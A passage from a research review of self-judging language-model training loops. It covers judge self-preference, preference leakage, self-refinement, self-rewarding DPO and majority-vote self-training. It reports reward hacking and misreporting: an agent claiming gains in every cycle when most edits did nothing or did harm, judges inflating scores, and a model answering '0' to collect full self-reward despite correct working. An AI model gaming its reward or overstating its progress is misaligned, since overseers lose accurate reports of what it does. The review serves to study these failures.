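The largest gap concerns loops like that of Yuan and colleagues, where the judge changes along with the policy. Near a fixed point, whether a small disturbance in such a loop grows or shrinks depends on how much of it returns in the next round. Suppose a model becomes one point more flattering, and the judge in turn becomes more tolerant of flattery. If each round reproduces 0.8 of the previous round's disturbance, it shrinks to about 0.1 points after ten rounds. If each round multiplies it by 1.2, it grows to about 6 points. The same algorithm and loss can therefore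 produce either a stable or an unstable value. No theorem so far supplies this factor for written verdicts, because it depends on what a particular model rewards when it reads its own answers.

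## Tests of the judge, without any training

The proofs don't establish how a model scores its own writing, but researchers can measure this without training the model. They give a judge its own answers alongside other models' answers and check its verdicts against an outside standard. Most of this work concerns self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) studied news summaries and reported a positive correlation between how well a model recognised its own text and how strongly it favoured that text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka and Takahashi, 2024) found the bias in OpenAI's GPT-4 but attributed it to familiarity, because models overrated easily predicted text relative to human raters, whether or not they had written it.

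If the judge prefers its own answers because it recognises them, it would add a similar bonus to everything the model writes in a self-judging loop. If it prefers them because they are familiar, it would favour the model's most typical answers, and its written verdicts would partly reinforce the model's habits, as the log-probability reward of Fu and colleagues does.

### Bias or better answers?

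The simplest measure is how often a judge prefers its own answer to another model's. A strong model scores high on this measure even without bias, because its answers often are better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore subtract the share of comparisons that the judge's answers deserve to win, which they call $\mathrm{Acc}$. Let $\mathrm{LSP}$ be the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better, and $\mathrm{ILSP}$ the same average when it is worse. Then

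$$\mathrm{Bias} = (1-\mathrm{Acc})\,\mathrm{ILSP} - \mathrm{Acc}\,(1-\mathrm{LSP}).$$

Suppose a judge's answers deserve to win 80% of the time. If it votes for its own answer 95% of the time when that answer is better than the competing one and 45% of the time when it is worse, it votes for itself 85% of the time overall. The measured bias is only five points, even though the judge votes for nearly half of its own inferior answers.

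Testing a judge requires an outside source to decide which answer is better. Mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions have known answers or tests that a program can run. For open-ended writing, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used verdicts from three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as its gold standard. It acknowledges that stronger models might give better labels, and that biases towards an authoritative or emotional tone may remain. Models from different families can also make the same error, as Zhou's three judges did.

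Even when the right answers are known, self-preference is hard to measure, because a model that got a question wrong often can't tell a right answer to it from a wrong one. A judge that guessed would choose its own wrong answer half the time, and an $\mathrm{ILSP}$ of 50% would look like severe self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues control for this by keeping the question and the better answer but replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. They count only the difference between the two results as self-preference. The table gives some of their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The middle column is the first minus the last.

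| Judge | Support for its own wrong answer | Support for another model's wrong answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |

Over 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues conclude that only 10.4% of measured self-preference remains after the control. That figure matches a plain average of the relative changes for 50 pairings of model and dataset, excluding summarization. A judge whose difference falls below zero counts in such an average as a reduction of more than 100%, so it offsets a judge like Qwen2.5-72B, which kept about a third of its original figure on MMLU. Self-preference is therefore small on average in these older models but substantial in some of the larger ones. Asking the judge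 to reason before voting helped in some cases and made the Qwen models worse.

The control reversed the result on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supported their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than they did other models' inferior summaries. This counts against recognition as the main cause, though GPT-5, rather than people, judged which summaries were inferior.

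For a training loop, whether a judge votes for wrong answers matters more than why. Even without self-preference, Qwen2.5-72B would have supported wrong answers about 43% of the time on these hard questions, so its verdicts would still have rewarded many errors.

### Newer models, and the effect of a label

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To remove writing style from the comparison, they had each model pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, 30 times. Every model then scored all 300 sets on a seven-point scale without being told which model had picked them. A simple classifier could still identify the model behind a set in 50.7% of cases, against 10% by chance.

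Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average score than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its sets among the best. After adjusting for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found that judges scored their own sets 0.18 points higher on average. The difference fell to 0.003 points when they excluded two judges that gave almost every set one of two adjacent scores.

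This is good evidence against a general tendency for judges to favour their own choices, but weaker evidence about any single judge. In an analysis that let the effect vary between judges, the average effect was not significant, but individual judges differed by roughly half a point. A self-judging loop uses one judge, so an average near zero across several is limited reassurance. The experiment also couldn't test for a preference for familiar phrasing, because the models only chose from ready-made sentences.

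In a second experiment, each set was labelled as the judge's "own selection" or as coming from "another language model", and half of these labels were false. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own, which averaged about 4.9, compared with about 4.5 for the others. The true source made almost no difference. A training loop that shows the judge only a prompt and an answer includes no such label.

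### Preference leakage between related models

A judge can also favour text from a model trained on the judge's own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged these students against each other. For a pair of students, the leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the pair's two teachers, averaged over both students. If the students are evenly matched, a score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other.

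| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Related versions in the same family | 8.9% |
| More distant versions in the same family | 2.8% |

These scores are for Mistral 7B students with GPT and Gemini teachers. The second row is the most relevant to a training loop, because the judge's preferences passed through two rounds of copying with little loss. But leakage was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, at −0.1% for one student model and 1.7% for the other. The score doesn't show whether those two judges were fair, because it measures only disagreement between them. If both overrate the same feature, their errors cancel.

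Li and colleagues showed judges one answer at a time and asked whether their own student had written it. The judges were right 41% to 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. A small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time. In a rerun with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut leakage for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Judges therefore seem to respond to features such as tone and layout without identifying the writer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) sets out a direct test of the role of familiarity, in which judges never score their own outputs and the researchers record how probable each answer is under the judge's own model.

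Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming. Most questions about values are open-ended.

### When a biased verdict changes the model

In Yuan and colleagues' training loop, the same model writes and scores all four candidate answers. If it adds the same bonus to everything it wrote, all four scores rise equally and the same answers win and lose. Standard tests of self-preference compare a judge's work with someone else's, so they can find a large bias that has no effect on such a loop.

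Drift depends on whether the score and the trait vary together among the candidates. For a small training step, the exact solution of the penalized objective changes the average level of a trait $t$ on a prompt by approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,t)}{\beta},$$

where the covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to receive higher rewards. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, the judge scores flattering answers 0.2 higher, and $\beta$ is 1. The covariance is 0.05, so flattery rises by about five points. If 98% of the answers already flatter, the same biased judge adds only about 0.4 points, because it rarely has a candid answer to mark down. A preference for familiar text can likewise move a value only if the more familiar answers also differ in that value.

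Leakage also depends on the training method. Li and colleagues compared ways of passing on the preferences of GPT-4o and Gemini. Fine-tuning a student on text the teachers wrote produced the leakage score of 23.6%. When the teachers only ranked pairs of sampled answers and DPO trained the student on those rankings, the score was 5.2%. Putting example answers in the prompt, with no training, gave −2.7%. A self-judging loop is closer to ranking, so the 23.6% figure probably overstates how much of a judge's preferences one round would pass on. But a loop runs for several rounds, and Li and colleagues tested only one.

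### Revising a text on the model's own feedback

A judge's verdict can also change an answer without any training. In self-refinement, a model criticises a draft, rewrites it and repeats the process. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) applied this to 23 personal essays for college applications. One copy of GPT-3.5 scored and criticised each essay and another rewrote it, for five rounds. Both had a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style. Twenty-three human annotators scored the results by the same rubric, and none saw two versions from the same sequence of rewrites.

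The model's scores and the human scores began close together. Over the rounds, the model's scores rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The model's basic ability to judge stayed the same because its weights never changed.

A fresh copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and the judge share blind spots, so the rewriting finds text that both overrate. The fresh copy's scores don't fit this explanation well, since it had the same blind spots but didn't inflate its scores. The conversation history seems to have raised the judge's scores. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was clear when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when both saw three rounds instead of one. It was no longer statistically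 significant when one saw more rounds than the other.

The inflated scores in the essay experiment may not carry over to training loops that judge every answer separately, though agents that work in one long conversation are still at risk of them. Zhou's trained model, however, did fool a frozen judge working in a fresh context.

The essay experiment also contains some evidence in favour of self-criticism. Human and model scores for grammar and punctuation rose together throughout. GPT-4's scores were still too high in the middle rounds, but human ratings of its essays improved towards the end. Pan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which repeated self-refinement considerably improved computer code. Grammar and code are easier to check for errors than a personal essay is to judge for quality, and a model can often find errors that it failed to avoid.

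### When the text doesn't show whether a change worked

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested how much it matters what the judge can see. An AI agent edited a sign-up page to attract more users. A simulation that the agent couldn't reach counted how many of a fixed group of visitors would sign up, and this count averaged 33.3 at the start. One of three kinds of gate decided whether to keep each edit: the agent's own report, a stronger model that read the files and the changes, or the simulation itself. Each kind of gate ran three times for six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles.

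The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but 56% of its edits brought no gain or did harm. In one run that relied on the agent's own report, the first three edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three added testimonials and similar features that sounded equally sensible, and sign-ups fell to 91. The agent's judgement worked while obvious improvements remained and failed once they ran out, so the failure would not have shown up in a test of only three cycles.

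The stronger judge was more selective, but 44% of the edits it accepted made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. Average sign-ups ended at 77 with the agent's own report, 87 with the stronger judge and 113 with the simulation.

Park and Choi then changed the task so that success was visible in the page itself, with five requirements such as an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. The same stronger judge now accepted no useless edits. The agent's own reports were still unreliable, and half of the edits accepted on the basis of those reports achieved nothing. Self-assessment can therefore fail even when checking is easy, if the model doesn't check. Park and Choi also cite EvilGenie, a study of coding tasks where a model judge detected cheating very effectively and hidden tests added little.

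The pilot used one agent model, and its simulation makes the judge's task unusually hard. The files don't show how strongly the simulated visitors respond to page length or testimonials, so even an expert would have had to guess. The simulation also rewarded removing email verification, which the judge had reasonably rejected as likely to inflate the count with unverified users. The registered definition of a false improvement covered only edits with exactly zero effect, and no gate accepted such an edit on the original task. Park and Choi later added harmful edits to the definition and disclose the change.

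Only some values can be judged from the answer alone. A reader can often see that an answer flatters the user, but whether medical or financial advice served the user well depends on what happened afterwards.

Loops that revise instructions instead of answers can go wrong in a similar way. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a loop that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. The new instructions left the judge unable to grade at all, yet the measured error fell slightly.

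### Drift without training in SAHOO

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) present a system for detecting drift during "recursive self-improvement". They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 63 tasks each in coding, school mathematics and truthfulness, for up to 20 cycles. In each cycle, they evaluate an answer, write the evaluation into a new prompt and ask the model again. Their notation includes a new model for every cycle, but they describe no change to the weights. *SAHOO* therefore tests repeated revision, and its results can't show whether training would preserve a value.

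Its Goal Drift Index compares later answers with the first one. It is a weighted sum of four distances:

- meaning, measured by comparing numerical representations of the two texts (weight 0.38);
- the spread of recent answers, using the same kind of representation (0.29);
- format, such as length, number of lines and use of lists (0.21);
- word frequencies (0.12).

Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights to human labels of drift on a small set of tasks. None of the four distances measures a value directly. If a model first says an investment is safe and later says it is not, the format and most of the words stay the same, so the index may barely move. If the model turns a paragraph of sound advice into a bulleted list, the index rises even though the advice is unchanged. Correcting a wrong answer also raises the index.

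The average index was between 0.32 and 0.35 in the three domains, below a threshold of 0.44. One of the rules ends a run when the index passes that threshold, which helps keep the averages down. Sahoo and colleagues did no comparison run without monitoring and say only that one would probably have drifted more. Their account of the runs is also inconsistent. They report the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%, and they count 3,780 cycles, the full 20 for all 189 tasks, although the rules should have ended many runs early.

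Quality scores rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. But the system scored each answer against a reference solution and used that evaluation to write the next prompt, so the gains are weak evidence that a model can correct itself without outside feedback. Park and Choi cite earlier research in which self-correction without such feedback failed to improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

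SAHOO's separate checks for forbidden behaviour come closer to measuring values than its drift index does. The checks detected no violations in coding or mathematics but 170 in the truthfulness tasks, including 91 cases of invented facts and 48 of overconfidence. Sahoo and colleagues report that violations were most frequent in the middle cycles. There was no comparison run, so it is unclear whether the revising caused them.

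## Training loops scored on helpfulness

Later work on self-rewarding models starts from results that Yuan and colleagues published in January 2024. They tracked both the model's answers and its judging as their loop ran. They tested the answers on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 everyday requests on which GPT-4 chooses between the model's answer and one by GPT-4 Turbo. They tested the judging on human-ranked answers from the Open Assistant dataset that the loop never trained on.

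| Measure | $M_1$, seed data only | $M_2$, one self-judged round | $M_3$, two self-judged rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Pairs of answers that the judge ordered as people did | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers with a perfect score that people had also ranked first | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

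The judge's growing agreement with human rankings is the best evidence for self-correction in this experiment. The loop couldn't alter those rankings, and it added no new examples of judging after the seed stage. If training had only strengthened the judge's existing errors, agreement should have stayed level or fallen. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following the judging instructions, so the judge would have applied the same rubric more accurately.

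The two self-judged rounds together raised agreement by only 3.0 points, though, compared with 13.6 from the seed examples of judging, which were filtered using human rankings. The test set has only 541 examples, so part of that 3.0 could be noise. Two of the five measures of judging also did not rise in the last round. One was how often an answer with a perfect score was also people's first choice, which matters because the loop trains the model towards the answers it scores highest.

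People had also ranked answers written by other people, and these may differ from the much longer answers that $M_3$ produces. *EvoRS* (2026), a study of judges that change during training, points out more generally that accuracy on a fixed test doesn't show whether a judge can still tell the current model's answers apart.

### Longer answers

Answer length more than doubled over the two rounds, even though the judging prompt reserves its fifth point for answers "without extraneous information". Some of the extra text may have helped users, but model graders often favour longer answers, and the win rates in the table aren't adjusted for length. As a check, three of the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and later models beat the baseline by wider margins. The researchers could still see when one answer was twice as long, so length may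 have influenced their choices too. With 50 prompts, a percentage is also uncertain by up to 14 points either way.

Scores on tests with fixed answers didn't rise with the win rate. From $M_1$ to $M_3$, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on the factual questions of Natural Questions. It stayed level on MMLU. Yuan and colleagues had expected little change because their training prompts had little to do with such tests. The higher win rate therefore came from how the model used and presented its existing knowledge. Without a safety evaluation, it is unclear what else changed.

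Answers may also grow longer for reasons other than a biased self-judge. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral 7B on preference pairs ranked by PairRM, a separate model. With the same prompts and ranker, the trained model's answers averaged 1,623 characters when other models had written the answers in the pairs, and 2,198 when Mistral had written them itself. Further rounds made its answers longer still. Stronger starting models generally had less of this problem.

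Growing length can still be a useful warning. Zhou ran a loop on mathematics problems five times with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge. In three runs the judge passed more answers without any gain in correctness, and only in those runs did the answers grow much longer.

### What happened in a third round

Yuan and colleagues stopped after two self-judged rounds. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar loop for three rounds as a baseline for their own method, DICE. They started with two small models already trained with one round of DPO, one built on Llama 3 8B and the other Zephyr 7B. Each model scored its own answers using Yuan and colleagues' five-point prompt. GPT-4 Turbo graded the results, with no human graders.

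The table gives the raw win rate and the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

| Self-judged rounds | Llama, length-controlled | Llama, raw | Zephyr, length-controlled | Zephyr, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.20% | 15.50% | 12.69% | 10.71% |
| 1 | 20.30% | 21.31% | 15.36% | 17.81% |
| 2 | 21.80% | 22.42% | 14.14% | 17.89% |
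| 3 | 16.86% | 19.78% | 13.95% | 17.23% |

Llama's length-controlled rate fell below its starting point in the third round. The drop of nearly five points is well outside the sampling error of about 1.4 points for 805 prompts at these rates, but it comes from a single training run. Zephyr's decline after the first round is small enough to be noise.

DICE itself also fell in the third round, from 27.55% to 20.61% on Llama and from 20.71% to 14.02% on Zephyr. It uses no written verdicts. Its score for an answer is

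$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|,$$

where $\pi_t$ is the current model, $\pi_{t-1}$ is the one before it, and $\alpha$ sets a penalty on the answer's length $|y|$. An answer scores well if the last round of training made it more probable, so each round continues in the direction of the previous one. Without the penalty, winning answers in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than losing ones.

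Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that the third round failed because they reused the same prompts in every round, while other teams brought in new ones. They didn't test this. They also suggest that the baseline made only modest gains on Llama because scores from 0 to 5 are too coarse to separate good answers. Coarse scores can't explain why DICE also fell, because its scores are continuous.

### Were repeated prompts to blame?

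Other experiments give the explanation mixed support. Shen and colleagues generated new prompts in every round and kept the total number of training pairs constant. Many small rounds were more stable than a few large ones and reached a higher peak, which fits the explanation. But each round also brought fresh answers and a new reference model, so the new prompts may not have caused the improvement. The judge was also PairRM rather than the model being trained, so the result is weak evidence about self-judging loops. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by running the same self-judging loop once with repeated prompts and once with new ones.

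There is better evidence that the training method is partly responsible. *TPMM-DPO* reports a similar decline for ordinary iterative DPO, whose length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7% in the second round to 23.4% in the third. Including earlier models in the reference prevented this decline, with third-round win rates of 31.6% for a simple average of those models and 38.8% for a weighted combination.

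Repeated DPO can also do harm without self-judging. When Chen, Liu and colleagues gave Zephyr a second round of DPO on a fixed set of existing preference pairs, its length-controlled win rate fell from 13.40% to 4.96%. The same treatment slightly improved Llama. The researchers chose the strength of the KL penalty based on first-round results and kept it for later rounds, but a setting that suits one round may be wrong for the third.

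Gains can also level off early in models that don't judge themselves. *LegalDrill* (2026) trained small models on legal reasoning with a stronger model as teacher and a separate judge, and most of the improvement came in the first two of four iterations.

Some loops have reached higher scores. Shen and colleagues list a length-controlled win rate of 34.9% for a self-rewarding version of Llama 3 8B Instruct, while Chen, Liu and colleagues list 22.9% for the ordinary model. The third-round decline is therefore common, but may be avoidable.

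### Judging one step at a time

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted the loop to mathematics in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They had noticed that GPT-4o agreed with human judgements 88% of the time when it compared single steps, but only 32% when it scored whole solutions. The model therefore writes six candidates for the next step and compares every pair. The step with the most wins continues the solution, and DPO trains the model on the best and worst steps. If all six tie, the model goes back one step.

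One study ran three rounds of self-judged training on the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math and graded their final answers on six tests with known solutions. The smaller model's average rose from 51.3% to 55.7%, and the larger one's rose from 55.9% to 60.6%. In an ordinary loop that scored whole solutions, the larger model's average rose from 57.1% to 58.7%, then fell to 58.5% and then 55.8%.

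This looks like another third-round collapse, even though the number of training questions had grown from 400 to 800 and then 1,200. But two of the six tests are short competition papers, and the whole fall comes from two lost answers out of 30 on one and four out of 40 on the other. Averages over the other four tests give a steadier picture:

| Loop | Size | Before the self-judged rounds | After three rounds |
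|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solutions | 7B | 64.1% | 65.0% |
| Single steps | 7B | 64.0% | 66.5% |
| Whole solutions | 72B | 69.6% | 69.8% |
| Single steps | 72B | 69.3% | 70.6% |

Judging single steps helped a little, and judging whole solutions achieved almost nothing but did no clear damage.

The judge didn't improve over the self-judged rounds. On 500 test pairs, the 7B model's accuracy was 92.8% before them and 92.2% after, and the 72B model's was 95.6% both times. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe a dip and a recovery in between, but the changes from one round to the next were only one to six pairs. The labels came from a reward model and OpenAI's o1, so accuracy here measures agreement with those models rather than with people. Most of the judge's skill also came from o1, which wrote the seed examples that raised the 7B model's accuracy from 57.2% to 92.8%.

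The style of the solutions did change, in a way that a grader checking only final answers would miss. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 72B model went from 8.4 steps per solution to 5.5, but the average step became more than 50% longer, so the total length hardly changed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues link the longer steps partly to what the model prefers as a judge.

### Newer models and continuous updates

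Several studies from 2026 update the model continuously instead of in a few large rounds. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with itself as the judge and tested it on four sets of open-ended questions in medicine, science and research. The results came close to those with much larger judges, including Qwen3-30B. Shen and colleagues had found something similar with a single round of training. Mistral 7B reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.0% with itself as the judge, 20.5% with the larger Mixtral 8x7B and 23.9% with PairRM. A model's own judgments can therefore be nearly as useful as another language model's for raising a helpfulness score.

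*RecurSE* (2026) provides the newest evidence that a judge can improve itself. It trains only the judging. One copy of a model grades answers against written rules, and a second copy, updated along with it, checks the first one's reasoning and supplies the reward. Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-E4B-it and Qwen3.6-27B all improved on held-out medical, summarization and professional benchmarks, and an updated checker worked better than a frozen one. This is broader support for self-correction than the three-point gain that Yuan and colleagues found, but it doesn't test what happens to a model that learns to write for such a judge. *RecurSE* describes the improvement as bounded and conditional on separate monitoring of whether the reward is valid.

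In *StraTA* (2026), an AI agent marks its own problematic steps as it works through a task. Over 50 training steps, the accuracy of its marking rose from 72.6% to 90.1%, measured against GPT-5.5's judgements rather than people's. The agent's judgements supplied only an auxiliary reward, so the result is weak evidence about a loop that has no other source of reward.

Even when a second model grades the answers, it can be unclear whether training improved them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against separate judges until nearly every answer earned the maximum reward. Scores from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, indicated that the models trained with non-reasoning judges had severely hacked their reward, while those trained with reasoning judges kept improving, slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then suddenly fast. The study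 attributes this pattern to the models discovering "effective strategies for achieving high rewards", which could mean better writing or writing that also misleads the larger model. Human ratings would help settle which.

### Three explanations for the early ceiling

The win rate can stop rising for at least three reasons besides the training method. The judge may no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones, the answers may have become too similar, or the grader may reward a style the model has already learned.

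The evidence on the judge is indirect. Scores can bunch together, as they did when Yuan and colleagues left out the seed examples of judging, but in their main experiment the number of usable pairs rose between rounds. DICE declined even though it avoids ties, but a score that separates two answers can still rank the wrong one first.

Shen and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.86 between winning and losing answers when one model had written both, against 0.64 when they came from other models. That comparison doesn't show whether the similarity grows from round to round. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that it does, and argues that the DPO update then shrinks towards zero. A shrinking update would help explain why a model stops improving, but it is a weaker explanation for why one gets worse. Shen and colleagues suspect instead that trying to separate two nearly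 identical answers makes the update too large. Recording the size of the updates in each round would show which explanation is right.

Zephyr's two win rates show how much style can affect the grader. After two rounds, its raw win rate had risen seven points, but its length-controlled rate had risen only 1.5. The controlled rate corrects only for length, so a confident tone or a tidy layout could still account for part of a gain.

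People could distinguish the three causes by comparing answers from the last rounds, including some pairs matched for length and layout.

| Cause of the ceiling | What people would find | What should restore progress |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can't tell which answer is better | Clear differences that the judge misses or gets backwards | Correct labels for the same answers |
| The answers have grown alike | Little to choose between them | More varied answers |
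| The grader rewards style | A different trend from the grader's once length and layout match | Nothing in the loop; the measurement has to change |

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) uses a method suited to the first row. It replaces the model's own labels with an oracle's, separately for training the model to write answers and for training it to judge them. If correct labels for the answers remove the ceiling, the judge caused it. Otherwise, the cause is the answers, the training method or the grader.

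### What a helpfulness score can reveal about values

A helpfulness score can show that a loop has badly damaged a model, because answers that consist of repeated phrases or ignore the request will lose most comparisons. Changes in values are much harder to detect, partly because the tests contain few questions about them. When Yuan and colleagues sorted the 805 AlpacaEval prompts by topic, 48 were about cooking and only 15 were about philosophy, ethics or ideology. Reversing its position on all 15 could change a model's win rate by at most 1.9 points.

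Adding more ethical questions wouldn't be enough if the grader still scored only quality, because two well-written answers can defend opposite conclusions. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained Gemma-4 E4B on moral questions with this kind of quality-based reward. The model writes eight arguments, compares all 28 pairs in both orders, and counts a pair as a tie if the order changes the verdict. It judges logic, rhetoric and how well an argument deals with other views, and its overall preference becomes the reward. The paper's title describes the trained models as "decisive but pliable", a combination that a quality score alone would not reveal.

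Yuan and colleagues suggested that safety might also improve over the rounds, as better judges caught problems that earlier ones missed. Their results can't support that yet, because although the judge came to agree more with people about which answers were better overall, a model can improve at that while becoming more willing to help with harmful requests.

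## Training loops where the right answer is known

Several teams have tested self-judging loops on mathematics and science problems, which have correct answers that don't depend on a grader's taste. The reward comes from the model's agreement with itself or its confidence, and the researchers use the answer key only to measure accuracy. This lets them see directly when the model exploits the reward, without inferring it from style or length.

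These loops also run longer than the DPO loops scored on helpfulness. They use reinforcement learning with hundreds of small updates, called steps, and the model writes new answers before each step, so slower failures have time to appear.

### Self-rewarded training by majority vote

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had been pretrained on a large amount of mathematics. At each step, the model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The majority-vote reward is 1 for solutions that reach the most common final answer to their problem and 0 for the rest. The update weights each solution by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If 20 of the 32 solutions agree, the average is 0.625, so those 20 get an advantage of 0.375 and become more probable, while the other 12 get −0.625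 and become less probable. If all 32 agree, every advantage is zero.

The team ran this on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past papers of AIME (an American mathematics competition), and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection. Parallel runs used the true answers as labels. On held-out competition problems, the best self-rewarded models were about twice as accurate as the original model. After training on MATH or AIME problems, they matched the models trained on true answers. After training on DAPO, they reached about 75% of the final accuracy of models trained on true answers.

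On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the run with true answers kept improving slowly. As accuracy fell, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The collapsed model wrote a string of almost random tokens, followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. A similar collapse occurred on MATH after more than two passes through the problems.

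Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can maximize the training objective by giving the same answer to every question, because it then always agrees with itself. Agreement was strongly linked to truth at the start of the run, but that link failed even though the scoring rule never changed and the votes were counted correctly.

They tried three ways of avoiding the collapse:

- Early stopping ends the run when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding out 1% of DAPO was enough, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test.
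- Fixed labels come from the original model's votes and stay the same throughout. Training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy.
- Easier problems delay the failure. Training on the easiest third of DAPO showed no exploitation after three passes, even when the model's own level of agreement decided which problems counted as easy.

Early stopping needs some true answers, but the other two can work without any. The success of fixed labels also suggests that updating the judge was part of the problem. The original model's majority vote can be wrong, but it can't shift during training towards the answers that the trained model most easily repeats.

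### Five rewards and three kinds of failure

He and colleagues tested whether the rise and fall was specific to one reward or one choice of settings. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small general model, on DAPO and measured accuracy on AIME and AMC, another American competition. Under majority voting, the model at first matched or exceeded one trained on true answers. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and the rewards agreed less and less with those the answer key would have given.

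They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the KL penalty and the number of solutions per problem. Some of these choices mattered a good deal, but nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even when they combined everything that had made training steadier, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. This is good evidence that ordinary tuning delays the collapse without preventing it, but their claim that collapse is inevitable is stronger than a search over settings on small models can establish.

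Four other rewards, each with its own tuned settings, also led to decline, in different ways.

| Reward | What scores highly | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The commonest final answer | Slow loss of accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Slow loss of accuracy |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole answer | Answers became very short |
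| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Answers filled with repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Answers filled with repetition |

The reward for probability favours short responses because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response, while the two rewards that average over tokens favour predictable repetition. Majority voting avoids both effects because it depends only on the final answer.

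The ranking of rewards may not carry over to other models. Self-certainty was one of the two slowest rewards to fail in this comparison, but in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that it collapsed in every setting they tried. They tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and science, without tuning separately for each reward.

### Full reward for answering 0

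The clearest example of exploitation is a run in which Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems by majority vote. The model improved for a while and then collapsed after 500 steps. They show two of its solutions from step 846. In one, the model correctly calculated that a sugar solution of a given strength required 68.4 grams of sugar. In the other, it correctly derived $\tau_0/k$ as the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque $\tau_0$ and friction proportional to speed. In both cases it then gave 0 as its final answer. All the sampled solutions agreed on 0, so each earned the full reward.

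These two solutions show that the model could still do the science. The reward depended only on the last line, and training had taught the model to write a last line that didn't follow from its reasoning. A judge that read the reasoning, or a person reading a few answers, might have caught the contradiction.

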